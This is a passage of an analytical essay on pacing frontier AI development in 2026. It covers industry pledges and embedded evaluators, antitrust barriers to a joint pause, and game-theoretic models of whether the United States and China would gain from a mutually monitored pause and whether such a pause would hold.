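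Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Only Altman made a definite promise, that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. He later said that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

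In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined possible legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

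This time Anthropic had also slowed down. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks and would use the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Neither step depended on what rivals did. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay would halve a three-month lead. The delay is better evidence of intent than a declaration, but it is a small sacrifice and gives no assurance about the next model.

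Any agreement on pace also needs a way to measure progress. The superpowers had an easier task when they limited missiles in 1972, because they could count silos. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed most to recent gains. A cap on the computing power used in training would therefore miss much of the progress. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to a sixth each year, then after two years a company under a fixed cap could train a model that would need 36 times the cap today.

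### Evaluators inside the companies

The evaluators that Anthropic promised in September could be very useful to an agreement, because a company that slows down needs to find out quickly if a rival has not. Suppose training a model takes four months and testing it takes two more. Rivals that learned of the model only on its release would be six months late, which is longer than the usual gap between the leading American companies. Evaluators inside the company could notice when training began. Amodei wants them to examine the training process as well as finished models, check whether the company keeps its commitments, and report incidents. ABC News reports that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

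The companies keep some control over what evaluators publish. In October Anthropic gave this access to six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

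Some secrecy is reasonable, as it was when New START allowed warheads to be covered during inspections. But rivals need to know promptly whether a company is keeping to its limits, and redactions or delays could hide this. Evaluators could publish a yes or no answer without revealing trade secrets. For now, the companies have not agreed on any limits on pace for evaluators to check.

Evaluators also lack the power to punish. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a critic of the AI industry, objects that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. At Peach Bottom, the nuclear industry's inspectors achieved little until the regulator closed the plant. The assurance that evaluators provide could be enough without penalties only if AI companies are playing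 a coordination game.

### Why a joint promise may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds of agreement without considering any justification. Felstead calls agreements among competitors to limit output the paradigm example of what the law forbids. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

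Even a court that considered the justification might reject it. An engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from them. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and the risk of triple damages.

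The danger depends on how the companies design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers, once notified, pause work on similar models. They resume after investigating the capability and meeting defined safety thresholds. The table gives Felstead's assessment of three versions of the scheme and of a law that would require developers to pause.

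| How the pause works | What holds a developer to it | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each hires the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Its contract with the auditor | Moderate, because one firm's failed test cuts another's output |
| The developers sign a pausing agreement | Promises to one another | High, because a court may condemn it outright |
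| Congress requires pauses | The law | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Without legislation, stronger commitments carry more legal risk. Verification, penalties for leaving and duties to notify rivals would help the companies trust one another, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

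In theory, the companies could restrain one another without promising anything. A company playing tit for tat could slow down for a month, then keep to the slower pace only if it saw its rivals slowing too. American courts generally allow competitors to respond to one another like this if they have no agreement to do so. But the companies would need a shared understanding of what counts as slowing down, and if they reached one by talking, a court might call it an agreement.

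### The lawsuit and the exemption

Four subscribers made that argument on 18 September, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to improve their products more slowly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that their complaint cites no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and another executive's public response as an acceptance, and they allege an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

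The plaintiffs also argue that the companies' own statements show they knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway. Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

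The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety fears are fake, but sincere fears will not be a defence if a court treats the slowdown as an agreed limit on output. The plaintiffs must first prove an agreement, though, and Musk's remark that "Dario is right" does not commit SpaceXAI to any specific restraint. No court had certified the case as a class action by early October, according to Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*.

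A lawsuit can discourage cooperation even if it fails. Suppose that a slowdown cost ten million subscribers $5 each per month for half a year. The damages would be $300 million, or $900 million once tripled. If expected legal costs reduce the payoff for mutual restraint in the earlier coordination game from 4 to 3.5, a company must be 80% sure that its rival will also slow down, instead of two-thirds sure, for restraint to be worthwhile. If they reduce the payoff to 3, restraint is never the better choice.

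AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. Speaking for himself in September, he had said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while lobbying for new rules (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026) also call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

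The companies may not need an antitrust exemption for everything they want to do. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. His argument is compatible with Felstead's warning, because agreeing when to stop training limits output and sharing a testing method does not. The law therefore leaves the most room for cooperation that requires the least sacrifice from the companies.

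Felstead would like the federal agencies to issue guidance on when an arrangement to pause could survive a legal challenge. Guidance would help, but state attorneys general and customers could still sue.

### Are the leaders protecting their lead?

On the night Amodei's first essay came out, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that "this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape regulation for their own benefit. Anthropic did have a commercial interest to protect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace.

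A joint slowdown suits the leader. Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B, and both delay their next models by six months. A is still three months ahead and has longer to profit from the model it already sells. If A delays alone, it ends up three months behind. A leader that cared nothing about safety might therefore call on everyone to slow down while refusing to go first.

Anthropic did go first in November, though only by six weeks. Its legislative proposals also fit the charge of regulatory capture poorly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should mostly remain free to regulate more strictly than Congress. Amodei also wrote that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes. A company trying to capture its regulators would normally want protection from both stricter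 state laws and lawsuits. But the exemption that Law360 describes is broader than the waiver in Amodei's essay, and small competitors would find it harder to bear the cost of audits and evaluators.

The companies may also have been trying to avoid harsher regulation. Congress was under pressure to act before the midterm elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

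Defenders of a slowdown can reply that the motive doesn't matter if the restraint is real. This has some force, since self-interest could hardly sustain cooperation if every selfish motive disqualified it. But oil producers in a cartel also show real restraint when they cut output to raise prices. A slowdown improves safety only if it covers the dangerous work and the companies use the time to make their models safer. They could jointly delay their products without pausing that work or making their models safer.

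Motive also affects how long a slowdown would last. A company that joins to protect its lead has no reason to stay once a rival overtakes it, whereas one that fears a catastrophe may still have a reason. Outsiders cannot observe motives, but they can examine the terms of the agreement. An agreement that limits only the most dangerous training, spares small developers and gives evaluators the right to report breaches would be of little use to a cartel.

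### Spending, staff and outsiders

Even a company that sincerely wants to slow down has financial commitments to meet. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments in a securities filing, mostly for computing and infrastructure, Fortune reported in November. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equalled about 13 years of revenue at that rate, and it will need rapid growth to meet them. A slowdown would delay the models that might bring this growth but leave the commitments in place, although Anthropic could use the spare computing power to serve more customers.

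Selling shares to the public adds to the pressure. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. Anthropic filed to go public the next month. Its public shareholders will have almost no control, according to Fortune, so they could not order it to speed up. But a fall in the share price could make it harder for Anthropic to raise money or attract staff with shares.

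Competition for staff can also encourage restraint. Amodei describes asking recruits who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it works best when Anthropic is ahead, which also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore drawing its rivals into a race to build superintelligent AI as well as a race to adopt safe practices. The incentive is also stronger for practices that require little sacrifice. OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's evaluators within hours, but agreeing to a long delay would be a much greater sacrifice.

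Meta and Amazon were not among the four companies whose leaders backed a slower pace on 12 September. If those four slowed down, they and other companies outside the group could free ride, like the outsiders in Barrett's model of treaties, and could also take the members' customers.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make this problem worse. Amazon released one called Ergo on 1 December. It passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*. If the leading developers stopped improving their models, customers would have less reason to pay for them as cheaper ones caught up. A developer that later joined the slowdown could not recall the copies people had already downloaded. But makers of open models learn from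 the leaders, so a slowdown among the leaders might slow them somewhat too.

Competition from Chinese developers sets a stricter limit on the slowdown. Amodei wrote in September that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. In the same essay, he hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability. But in the November passage that StanislavKrym quotes, he put the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. By his estimates, American companies probably could not gain that much time by themselves, even if all of them joined and no court objected. Export controls on chips, which he supports, might lengthen the lead, but otherwise China would have to slow down too.

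## Would the United States and China both gain from a pause?

The Chinese and American governments would each slow down only if they expected to be better off as a result. Each must prefer that both countries hold back rather than both race. Each must also prefer holding back to racing alone while the other holds back, or it will break the agreement. Researchers have modelled this choice several times, and most find that joint restraint could serve both countries if each feared disaster enough. They disagree about how much fear is enough and whether a country could ever gain by pausing alone.

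### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; final version 2016) describes the AI race that later models build on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a working AI, where *e* is the enmity between them. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

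Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. A team that lowers its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, but becomes one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. These effects balance when both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. If the enmity falls to 0.5, both teams choose complete safety.

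Knowing more about each other can make the teams less careful. If each team knows both teams' capabilities, the chance of disaster in this example rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind drops most of its precautions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that the effect of information varies. A state that overestimates its rival may put too much into speed, while one that learns it is far behind may give up the race. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory likely.

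In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival, and the teams cannot agree to stop. The more recent models drop one or both assumptions.

### RAND's test for restraint

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND model two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one with fewer precautions, and exactly one reaches AGI first. Restraint in this model therefore means slower, more careful development, not a complete halt.

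Let *A* be the payoff for coming first and *B* the payoff for coming second, so *A* − *B* is the winner's advantage. If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability *x*, which is below 0.5. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, the expected harm from a disaster.

When both hold back, each gets 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. A country that accelerates alone gets (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Holding back is the better choice if

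*c* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

The right-hand side is the extra chance of winning that a country gets by accelerating alone, multiplied by the winner's advantage. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, the extra chance is 0.3 and the advantage is 80, so *c* must exceed 24.

| This country | The other country | Payoff to this country if *c* = 10 | Payoff to this country if *c* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
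| Holds back | Holds back | 60 | 60 |
| Races | Holds back | 74 | 44 |
| Holds back | Races | 26 | −4 |
| Races | Races | 50 | 20 |

When *c* is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and when it is 40, they are in a coordination game. Mutual racing is an equilibrium in both cases. Once one country accelerates, both will lose *c*, so the other can't avoid that loss by holding back and would give up 24 in expected winnings.

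Greater fear does make the better equilibrium easier to reach. In this example, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival holding back is above 24/*c*. That threshold is 60% when *c* is 40 and 20% when *c* is 120.

Mutual restraint would also be easier to sustain if winning brought a smaller advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that people may overestimate what a country gains by winning. If *A* − *B* were 30 instead of 80, the threshold for *c* would fall from 24 to 9, and a *c* of 10 would be enough to make mutual restraint stable.

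AGI may take years to arrive, and AI earns money in the meantime. In a second version of the model, Abraham and colleagues let countries collect returns every round until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the countries can expect nine years of returns first. With *c* at 10, racing alone is still worth 14 more at the end, but a country will hold back if doing so earns it an extra 1.6 in each of those years. If the yearly chance is 50%, the countries can expect only one year of returns, and holding back would have to earn an extra 14 in that year.

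These returns may favour racing instead. With *c* at 40, holding back is worth 16 more at the end, but a country that earned an extra 2 a year by accelerating alone would collect 18 over nine years. More capable models usually sell better, so this seems the more likely case at present. It could change if hurried development caused small accidents and a public backlash, which the RAND paper suggests might happen.

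### A pause between equals

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human thinking in virtually every economically relevant field. Each of two states either races or pauses. If the state that wins has raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its system. If it has paused, there is no such risk. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, where *W* is the winner's advantage on a scale from 0 to 1. Both get −*D* if there is a disaster. A state's expected payoff is therefore

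*P*[*s* − (1 − *s*)*D*] + (1 − *P*)[*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*D*],

where *P* is its chance of winning, *s* is the chance that its own system would be safe, and *r* is the chance that its rival's would be. Both *s* and *r* are 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

*P* depends on how far ahead the leader is and how uncertain the technology is. When uncertainty is low, even a small advantage almost decides the race. At an uncertainty of 0.1, a state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by about 4.5.

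If two equal rivals face that uncertainty and *W* is 1, so that the loser gets nothing, each has a 50% chance of a safe win when both pause. A state that races alone wins 82% of the time, but some of those wins end in disaster. Its chance of a safe win is 69.5%, which is 19.5 percentage points higher than under a mutual pause, and its chance of disaster is 12.3%. If a disaster is more than about 1.59 times as bad as a safe win is good, racing alone is worse than pausing, so a mutual pause is stable.

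A state would have to fear disaster much more to pause while the other races. If both race, each has a 42.5% chance of a safe win, and the chance of disaster is 15%. A state that pauses alone cuts its chance of a safe win to 18.2%, but the chance of disaster falls only to 12.3%, because the racing state will probably win. Pausing alone therefore makes sense only if *D* is above about 8.86.

These thresholds divide the possible situations into four regions, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds.

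| Region | Stable outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Equal rivals, *D* below 1.59 |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | Equal rivals, *D* from 1.59 to 8.86 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Equal rivals, *D* above 8.86 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | A clear leader, moderate *D* |

Trust is a coordination game. A state needs to be 79% sure that its rival will pause when *D* is 2, but only 20% sure when *D* is 5.

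*D* measures how much worse a disaster is than defeat, on a scale where the gap between victory and defeat is 1. A government that regards subordination to its rival as almost as bad as destruction has a *D* close to zero, so it will race however terrible it thinks a disaster would be. Persuading governments that AI could kill everyone is therefore not enough, because they also need to believe that they could tolerate coming second.

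The exact figures are sensitive to the model's assumptions. Roussel and colleagues chose 15% after looking at surveys of AI researchers, in which median estimates of the chance of extinction were around 5% and an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. In the model, this figure determines both how dangerous racing is and how much speed a state gains by racing. If it is 5%, a mutual pause is stable only when *D* is above 2.93, and pausing alone makes sense only above 5.16. Doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 makes both kinds of pause easier, with thresholds of 0.76 and 2.16, because cutting corners is then less certain to bring victory.

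### A leader and a laggard

By Amodei's estimate, the United States is some months ahead of China, so the two are not equal rivals. The leader's edge in this model has no unit, so a lead in months can't be converted into it, but an example shows how a lead changes the incentives. If the leader has an edge of 0.2 and the other figures stay the same, the leader wins 88% of the time when both states pause or both race.

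| | Pauses if the other pauses, when *D* exceeds | Pauses even if the other races, when *D* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0 | 1.35 |
| Laggard | 3.56 | 16.4 |

If *D* is 2, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races whatever the leader does. Racing alone would raise the leader's chance of winning only from 88% to 97%, which is not worth a 15% risk of disaster. A mutual pause would leave the laggard with a 12% chance of winning, which it could raise to 38% by racing alone.

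Under a mutual pause, the laggard's payoff is 0.12 and the leader's is 0.88. Without one, the laggard's payoff rises to 0.21, the leader's falls to 0.51, and both face a 5.7% chance of disaster. Equal rivals with the same *D* of 2 could have sustained a mutual pause. The wider the gap, the higher *D* must be for the laggard to prefer a mutual pause, but a *D* above 4.18 is enough however far behind it is.

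The laggard is the reluctant party here because a mutual pause preserves the leader's advantage. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements that treat both sides equally, which the leader may be the one to refuse. Suppose an equal agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing and disaster are each worth 0. A leader with an 80% chance of winning and a 20% risk of disaster can expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 1.5, or 0.96, from racing, so it joins the agreement. If winning is worth 2, it can expect 1.28 and stays out unless the laggard offers concessions. Negotiators would therefore have to decide what happens to the American lead before they could know which government needed persuading.

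### Can a country gain by pausing alone?

A country never gains by pausing alone in the RAND model, but it sometimes does in Roussel and colleagues' model. This is because in the RAND model, both countries bear the full cost *c* if even one accelerates, no matter which reaches AGI first. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger depends on how careful the winner was, so a country that pauses still has some chance of winning and making the outcome safe.

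Changing this one assumption in the RAND model removes most of the disagreement. Suppose an accelerating country causes the loss of *c* only if it comes first. In the earlier example, a country that holds back alone comes first 20% of the time, so it faces an expected loss of 0.8*c* instead of *c*. Holding back alone is now worthwhile if 0.2*c* exceeds 24, so *c* must exceed 120. Mutual restraint becomes slightly harder to sustain, because *c* must exceed 30 instead of 24.

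Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion by assuming that a race is already under way and the rival will keep accelerating. If a disaster would hurt both countries equally whoever caused it, each country faces the same harm whether it waits or deploys, so the harm doesn't affect its choice. Even the prospect of a larger disaster would then deter neither country, and Tan expects that smaller AI disasters would not slow the race either. The RAND table shows the same effect, since a country whose rival races loses 24 by holding back whether *c* is 10 or 40. But the argument fails if the rival might also stop, or if the careful country might still win.

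Which assumption is more realistic depends on the danger. The RAND paper includes terrorists misusing AI and conflict between great powers in *c*, and one country's race could cause either even if the other finished first. Loss of control over the first superintelligence depends more on who builds it. Even then, a careful winner may not be safe for long, because the loser might go on to build its own system. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although they assume that the race ends when one state succeeds.

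Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, offer another reason to pause alone. They model two firms, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The danger in their model depends on how far the more capable firm has gone beyond what safety research can handle. When the leader stops, the danger falls as safety research catches up, at least until the rival overtakes the leader. The rival also wants to avoid a disaster, so it may stop before it adds to the danger. The leader can therefore gain by pausing first, even if the rival hasn't promised to stop.

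### What the models leave out

Fudenberg and Koh let the firms change speed at any time, whereas Roussel and colleagues have each state choose once, but their results are broadly similar. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint from an equal start is not. When the danger is intermediate, both are equilibria, and when it is high, only restraint is. Countries can revisit their choice, however, and Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to make sense only until further safety work is worth less than getting ahead of the rival. Two governments could both want a pause this year and disagree about ending it three years later. Repeated dealings can also let each government punish the other's breaches if it detects them in time.

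Other countries might join the race too. In the earlier example from the 2013 model, having five teams instead of two raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that companies generally race harder as their number grows, because each bears a smaller share of the danger that its own speed creates. When one company slows down, its rivals only partly match it. In Gan's main example, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates the engineering of AI systems to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common rule. If several other countries came close to the frontier, a pause between the United States and China would be more like one company slowing down alone than like a common rule.

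Both models treat a country as a single player, but a government's interests may differ from its country's. Suppose *c* is 40 for a country, but its leaders expect to leave office before half of that harm could occur. If they count only the harm that could occur while they are in office, their *c* is 20, below the 24 needed to make restraint worthwhile. Roussel and colleagues mention the four-year American presidential cycle as a reason a government might act against its country's long-term interest. Chinese leaders face no such elections, but they may have their own reasons to put the regime's survival ahead of the country's.

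The models also understate the downsides of a joint pause because they omit the losses to both countries from delaying new medicines and economic growth. To favor a pause, a government that expected large benefits soon would need to fear disaster more than these thresholds suggest.

### Shared beliefs without shared values

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries view the risks and rewards the same way. Suppose instead that the United States puts *c* at 40 and China puts it at 10. The less fearful government, whichever it is, is enough to wreck the agreement, as with two rival companies that disagree about the danger.

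If both governments estimate *c* at 40, mutual restraint is stable even if neither cares about the other's citizens, because each country's *c* counts only the harm to itself. The two governments need to agree about the danger, but they don't need to share values.

Values would still make restraint easier. Suppose *c* is 20, just below the threshold. A country then gains 4 by racing alone, getting 64 instead of 60, while its rival's payoff falls from 60 to 16. If each country weighted the other's payoff at just over 9% of its own, neither would race. A small amount of concern for the other side can therefore preserve an agreement that purely self-interested countries would break for a small gain, though it helps much less when the prize is large and the fear is weak.

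Each government must also believe that the other shares its fear. Suppose American officials think there is a 70% chance that Chinese leaders put *c* at 40, and an 80% chance that leaders who do would hold back. If Chinese leaders who are less afraid would certainly race, the overall chance that China holds back is 56%. That is below the 60% that the United States needs, so it races, and China may be making the same calculation.

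In the leader-and-laggard example, a mutual pause gives the leader an 88% chance of winning, so the laggard has good reason to suspect that the leader is exaggerating the danger to protect its position. Evidence that both countries' scientists can check would be more convincing than a declaration of concern, much as research helped governments agree that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger. They cite warnings from researchers and company leaders, polls in which 61% of Americans said that AI posed risks to humanity, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024 and concerns Western countries, so it is weak evidence of how Chinese leaders would compare a disaster with a defeat. Political action can also be reversed. The paper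 cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Roussel and colleagues conclude that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited, but that the conditions for one may be closer than people assume.

Safety research could weaken or strengthen the incentive to pause. If it made racing safer and cut *c* from 40 to 20, the RAND example would change from a coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress favours restraint, because a firm that waits for safety research to catch up can soon proceed safely. Research that gives countries a reason to wait may therefore help an agreement more than research that makes cutting corners less risky.

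Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, makes a more optimistic argument for sharing such research. In Young's model of many developers, shared knowledge becomes more valuable to each developer as more contribute, and cooperation can be in their interest if this effect is strong enough. Young derives the conditions for such cooperation but does not measure whether real AI developers meet them.

### Satisfying the laggard

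In the leader-and-laggard example, the laggard gains about 0.09 by racing against a pausing leader, while the leader loses 0.37. Both would therefore be better off if the leader paid the laggard 0.2 to pause, which is the kind of bargain that Coase described.

The leader could compensate the laggard by sharing the benefits of AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals to share AI resources and technology with countries that are not at the frontier, partly to give them a reason to join an agreement. In the example, the laggard would be willing to pause if *W* fell from 1 to about 0.66, so that coming second safely was worth about a third as much as winning. But if the leader's system protected the leader from retaliation, the laggard would have no way to punish a broken promise by the time the leader was due to share. A purely selfish leader would then break the promise,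 so a sensible laggard would not rely on it.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, look for a payment that the leading state would want to keep making. In their model, two states accumulate discoveries until one reaches a decisive technology. Regular cash payments to the laggard can fail because the leader keeps advancing while the laggard stands still. Eventually the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader stops paying. The laggard foresees this and would rejoin the race before the payments stopped. The leader foresees that and would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning repeats back to the first payment, so the deal never starts.

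Sharing knowledge can avoid this problem. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one. The gap stays the same, so the laggard remains close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. The laggard also receives technology that the leader has already tested, which reduces accidents. For some values in the model, the bargain works even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, because the laggard must weigh a small chance of winning against the cost of the research and the harm from any accident.

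The size of the gap can determine whether a deal is possible. In one of the paper's examples, the two sides can reach a deal only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one discovery, the laggard prefers to try to overtake, and if it is three or more, the leader is too confident to share. Surprisingly, lower stakes make this deal impossible. When the yearly cost of losing is reduced from 4 to 1, the leader has so little to fear from a race that it refuses to share at any gap.

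Stafford and Trager's main historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology to countries without the bomb. Many of those countries objected to a system that let a few states keep weapons it denied to everyone else. Several could have built their own within years. Before the United Nations approved the treaty in June 1968, the superpowers added promises to share civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so.

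Historians disagree about how much the exchange contributed. One, Swango, argues that the United States did not commit to helping countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and that it shared technology with some that never joined. Some studies even find that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to pursue a bomb. American and Soviet security guarantees also gave many countries less reason to want one.

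A similar bargain over AI would require much more from China. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard agrees to let the leader win, and the leader keeps developing the decisive technology instead of pausing. A government that fears subordination would be unlikely to accept this in return for older AI systems. The United States would also have to change its policy, since its export controls aim to keep China from getting advanced chips. Technology sharing might still support a pause by both countries, but the leader would then have no new discoveries to trade and could offer only what it already knows.

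## Would a pause between the United States and China hold?

Even if the American and Chinese governments both feared disaster enough to want a pause, each could still hope to gain by secretly continuing AI development while the other stopped. The risk of getting caught would have to deter them, and the monitoring needed to catch violations costs money. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much monitoring two rivals would need, how much they would pay for it, and how long a pause could last before they needed more monitoring than they were willing to buy.

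### The price of deterrence

Gan's main example has a leading country and a follower six months behind. In a pause, both stop making AI more capable but continue safety research. Each country assigns a value of 1 to survival and 4 to full control of the strategic position that AI brings, and expects half of that control if both pause or both advance. The chance of a catastrophe, which would wipe out both values, is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances alone and 40% if both advance. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. The table gives one country's payoff in each case.

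| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| This country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without monitoring, the pause is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, a country that discovers a breach in time can restart its own programme, and both then get the race payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because a country that kept pausing while the other raced would get only 0.6.

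Let *q* be the chance of timely discovery. A country that cheats can expect 1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*), compared with 2.5 for complying, so it complies if *q* is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. At that level of monitoring, a cheat would still succeed about two times in three, but the risk of losing 1.5 offsets the more likely gain of 0.7.

How much monitoring this takes depends on the response window. Suppose inspectors discover breaches at an average rate of *m* a month. The chance that they find a breach within *w* months is then *q* = 1 − *e*^(−*mw*), which reaches 32% when *m* × *w* is 0.383. With a window of 12 months, *m* must be at least 0.032, so inspectors must take at most about 31 months on average to find a breach.

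Each country pays 27*m* for monitoring in advance. A pause is worth 1.5 more to it than a race, so the largest *m* it will pay for is 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by the unrounded figure gives a critical window of 6.89 months. If the window is any shorter, the monitoring needed to deter a breach costs each country more than it gains by pausing instead of racing, and the countries will refuse to pay for it.

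### Why time runs out

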